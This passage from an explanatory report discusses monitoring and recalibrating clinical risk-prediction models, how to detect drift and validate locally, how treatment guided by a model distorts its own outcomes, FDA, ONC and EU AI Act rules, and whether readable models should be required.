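| New intercept, or new intercept and slope | Predictions and outcomes | Yes |
| Refitting | Inputs, outcomes and the means to train the model | Yes, for the owner or anyone with the same access |
| Replacement | A new model and patients to test it on | Yes |
| Changing one weight | The formula and permission to edit it | Not directly |

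### Detecting drift

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare predicted risks with outcomes every month or quarter, but outcomes take time. A hospital that predicts death within a year must wait a year to fully check this month's predictions, and QRISK3 predictions take ten years to fully check because they estimate ten-year risk.

Hospitals can check a model's inputs much sooner. When the Boston hospital changed its record system, a simple alarm for missing values could have shown on the first day that the old heart-rate code was empty. A change in the number of alerts is another early sign. *Longitudinal Model Shifts* mentions a hospital that turned off its sepsis model during the COVID-19 pandemic after the alert rate more than doubled. The German researchers counted cases year by year and found that mislabelled records had distorted the rates of some conditions, and this affected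 which years they could use.

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes in the records coincide with changes in model performance, using data from the Boston hospital for 2008 to 2019. They trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each year's data to predict death in hospital, then tested each model on every year. Separately, they measured how much the patients' recorded characteristics, diagnoses and procedures differed between years.

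The records fell into two groups of years, before and after the hospital adopted a new edition of the international diagnosis codes, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad categories. The grouping was significantly associated with the pattern in the models' performance. However, this was one large change at one hospital, so the result doesn't show that the method would catch subtler changes. Part of the analysis also compared patients who died with those who survived, which requires knowing their outcomes.

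Alarms that monitor a model's inputs can miss serious drift. EuroSCORE came to overestimate deaths because surgery and aftercare improved, and checking its inputs would not have revealed this. Alarms can also go off when nothing is wrong. A hospital that tests 181 inputs every week at the 5% significance level should expect about nine false alarms a week. With the seven inputs of NEWS2, it should expect about one every three weeks. A model with fewer inputs is therefore easier to monitor, whether or not it is interpretable.

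A readable model helps staff judge whether a drift alarm matters. If new monitors read heart rate five beats per minute too high and a logistic regression adds 0.02 to the log-odds for each beat per minute, staff can calculate that the predicted odds rise by about 10%. With a black box, an analyst can get a similar answer by adding five beats per minute to each patient's heart rate and running the model again.

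### Models that change their own outcomes

Comparing predictions with outcomes can mislead a hospital when treatment guided by the model prevents the deaths it predicts. Suppose 1,000 patients a year would each have a 20% risk of death without extra treatment. The model predicts this correctly, staff treat everyone above 15%, and the treatment halves the risk. 100 patients die instead of 200, so the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. An analyst who mistakes this for drift would recalibrate the predictions to 10%. Staff would then stop treating these patients, and 200 would die the following year.

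Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) warned in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more effective a model and the treatment it guides are, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. They recommended including the treatment in the model and pointed out that refitting is not always the best response.

Vaid and colleagues (2023) later simulated the problem with intensive-care records from New York and Boston. When they retrained models on patients whose outcomes had changed because of earlier predictions, the new models gave more false alarms while catching the same share of cases. A model for one outcome could also worsen a later model for a different outcome, because the later model was trained on patients whose care the first had altered.

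All of this can also happen with a readable model. The calculation with 1,000 patients would be the same for a point score, and the asthma rule arose in a similar way, except that doctors chose the treatment without a model.

If treatment prompted by the alerts has reduced deaths, predictions will be too high mainly above the treatment threshold, whereas if deaths have fallen for some other reason, they will probably be too high on both sides of it. A hospital can also record which patients received treatment because of an alert and estimate what their risk would have been without the treatment. Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would give the clearest comparison, but this is hard to justify once staff believe that the alerts save lives.

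### Repeated local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test for as long as the model is in use, instead of treating external validation as the ultimate test.

The hospital would start by running the model on its old records. It would then run the model in "silent mode", in which the software stores its predictions without showing them to staff, and compare the predictions with what happens to the patients. Because staff don't see the predictions, they can't act on them and change the outcomes. The hospital could then use these data to tune the model before switching on the alerts.

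The argument is strongest for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. Youssef and colleagues would question how a readmission model could perform equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, since patients, treatment and record-keeping differ so much between the three cities. They also point out that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two patient populations are, so a model's good performance at one hospital is weak evidence that it will perform well at another that seems similar.

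Their further suggestion that external validation may not be necessary goes too far. It's useful to know how much a model's performance varies between hospitals before buying it, and a single hospital can't learn that from its own patients. Many hospitals also have too few outcomes for a precise local test. The rule of thumb is 100 to 200 outcome events, so a hospital with an event rate of 4% would need 2,500 to 5,000 patients. A small hospital might need several years to treat that many, and by then the earliest results would be out of date.

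### Estimating errors before use

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, propose a way to estimate how a model will perform at a new hospital before any outcomes are available there. Their method uses the model's predictions without access to its internals, so it works on black boxes. It also needs records from the original hospital, where doctors tested only some patients for the outcome, and records from the new hospital, which don't include outcomes.

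The method first uses the tested patients at the original hospital to estimate how the model's error depends on patients' characteristics. It then averages the expected error over the new hospital's patients. Finally, it adjusts this average by the differences between actual and expected errors among the tested patients. This adjustment gives more weight to patients who resemble those at the new hospital or belong to groups that doctors rarely test.

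In a hypothetical example, a model has an average error of 0.10 for younger patients and 0.30 for older ones. At the original hospital, 80% of patients are younger. Doctors test 90% of the younger patients but only 40% of the older ones, so the average error among tested patients is 0.12. Correcting for the missing tests gives 0.14 for the whole hospital. At the new hospital, 60% of patients are older, and the expected error is 0.22.

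Ulichney and Coston tested the method on intensive-care records from several American hospitals. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. When they simulated the outcomes, and so knew the true error, their method was less biased at all three than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. With real laboratory results, the true error is unknown because doctors didn't test every patient. For a blood marker of heart strain, the error at the original hospital was significantly lower than the estimated error at two of the new ones.

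The method assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals, and that doctors' decisions to test depend only on those characteristics. Neither can be tested directly with the available data. When Ulichney and Coston simulated violations, every method became more biased. A hospital can therefore use their method as a warning about a difference in case mix, but not about a difference in treatment that changes patients' risks.

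Ulichney and Coston measured error as the average absolute difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which can favor predictions that are too low. For patients with a true risk of 10%, a prediction of 10% has an expected error of 0.18, but a prediction of zero has an expected error of only 0.10. A hospital should instead use the Brier score, which also works with their method and has the lowest expected error when the predicted risk equals the true risk.

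### Rules in the United States and Europe

In the United States, software that advises clinicians is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) medical device rules if it meets four legal conditions. One is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last revised on 29 January, explains how developers can meet this condition. It recommends that they identify the inputs, describe the method and the data in plain language, and report validation results. This applies to both simple and complex software, even if it is proprietary. The guidance is not legally binding, and it doesn't require a formula that clinicians can follow.

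The agency gives an example of software that fails the condition even though its developer trained it on 100,000 mammography cases from ten sites. The developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

When the FDA decides which risk software to oversee, urgency can matter more than readability. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the agency intends to oversee. The agency also intends to oversee software that raises sepsis alerts as a device, because staff have too little time to review the basis for an urgent warning. Software that does only a simple calculation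 isn't automatically exempt. One of the agency's examples of a device applies a scoring rule to a radiologist's report to indicate whether a patient with a suspected stroke should receive a drug.

Makers of AI devices can get approval for future updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application. *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), from the law firm Ballard Spahr, explains that the maker can then carry out those changes without applying again, although other changes may still need a new submission. Yearly recalibration would suit such a plan because the maker can specify the data, the calculation and the test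 beforehand. The FDA guidance is about performance testing, and a black-box model can meet its recommendations.

A separate American rule covers predictive tools in health-record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software has had to give users 31 facts about each tool it offers. These include who built and funded it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also have to manage the tools' risks. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the federal insurance for older people.

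In October 2026, the federal office for health information technology (ONC) issued a final rule that will remove these requirements. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) says that the rule as a whole will reduce burdens on developers and support innovation. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) puts the expected saving at $1.55 billion. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from the congressional audit office (GAO), the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027.

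Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC scaled back its original plan to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still eliminates the disclosures about predictive tools. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) had compared these disclosures to a nutrition label. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) criticises the change for weakening oversight when clinical AI needs more of it.

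Such disclosures can reveal faults that a formula doesn't, such as training data from unsuitable patients. A hospital can still demand the same facts in its vendor contract, though a small hospital has less power to insist.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets more requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Makers must test and declare a system's accuracy, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor its performance after sale. Organisations that use such a system must also monitor it and keep its logs. Users must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, but the Act does not require that they be able to follow the calculation.

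The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. They don't yet apply on either timetable.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Current, not binding | Disclosure, including validation results |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Current, not binding | Performance testing of each planned change |
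| US disclosure rule for predictive tools | Ends on 28 December 2026 or 1 January 2027 | Disclosure and risk management |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not yet applicable to medical devices | Disclosure, performance testing, monitoring and human oversight |

### Other high-stakes AI

Lenders and employers also predict outcomes from tabular data, so they can use interpretable models and the same repairs. They face the same problem of missing outcomes, since a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

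Some newer systems have no readable substitute. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a diagnostic AI that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, it diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. No point score can do this task, so a rule that allowed only readable models would exclude the system.

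Recalibration is also less useful for such a system. If it gives a diagnosis without a probability, there are no log-odds to adjust. An overseer can instead run the system on a fixed set of cases after every update, try it in silent mode on new patients, and compare its diagnoses with those doctors later confirm.

An AI that orders tests influences which diseases doctors confirm. If it never orders the test for a certain disease, the records may never show that it missed that disease. Hospitals could find such misses by sending a random sample of cases to doctors who choose the tests without seeing the AI's advice.

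Outsiders' access to a system matters more when nobody can interpret how it works. Researchers could find the racial bias in the cost algorithm without interpreting it, but they needed its scores and the patients' records. A developer that withholds its system's outputs, or forbids users from publishing test results, prevents this kind of check.

American regulators are still working out their approach. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess their risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. On those criteria, a system that can order tests itself would need more scrutiny than one that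 only suggests them to a doctor. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

### Requiring readable models

There is a strong argument for Rudin's proposal to require a readable model where it performs as well as a black box. People can find and correct faults in a readable model that testing on past patients would miss, such as the asthma rule.

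The main practical difficulty is deciding what "as well" means. At Yale, eCART was much more accurate than NEWS, so the requirement would not have forced the hospitals to use NEWS. But nobody tested a readable model with eCART's inputs, and an additive model might have done equally well. A regulator couldn't say whether eCART was allowed until someone built that model. Two models with the same average accuracy in a trial can also give the same patient very different risks, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable.

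A requirement would also need to define "readable". The readmission model is additive, but it has more than 4,400 terms, and in practice nobody could check them all. A limit on the number of terms would solve this but might exclude useful information. Regulators would also have to require publication, because a readable formula achieves little if its owner keeps it secret. Some companies might then choose not to develop a model that competitors could copy.

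People may also trust a readable model too much. In experiments where people predicted apartment prices with a model's help, seeing the coefficients sometimes made them worse at correcting the model's obvious mistakes. A hospital that spends money replacing black boxes may have less left for checking predictions against outcomes, which every model needs.

Rudin also suggests a weaker rule, that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This would burden developers much less than a ban, since a regression is quick to fit, and hospitals could see how much accuracy they gain by using a model they can't read. But a developer could make the black box look better by fitting the regression carelessly, as in many of the unfair comparisons. The rule would therefore have to require developers to build both models with the same patients, the same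 available inputs and equal effort, and to test both on patients from somewhere else.
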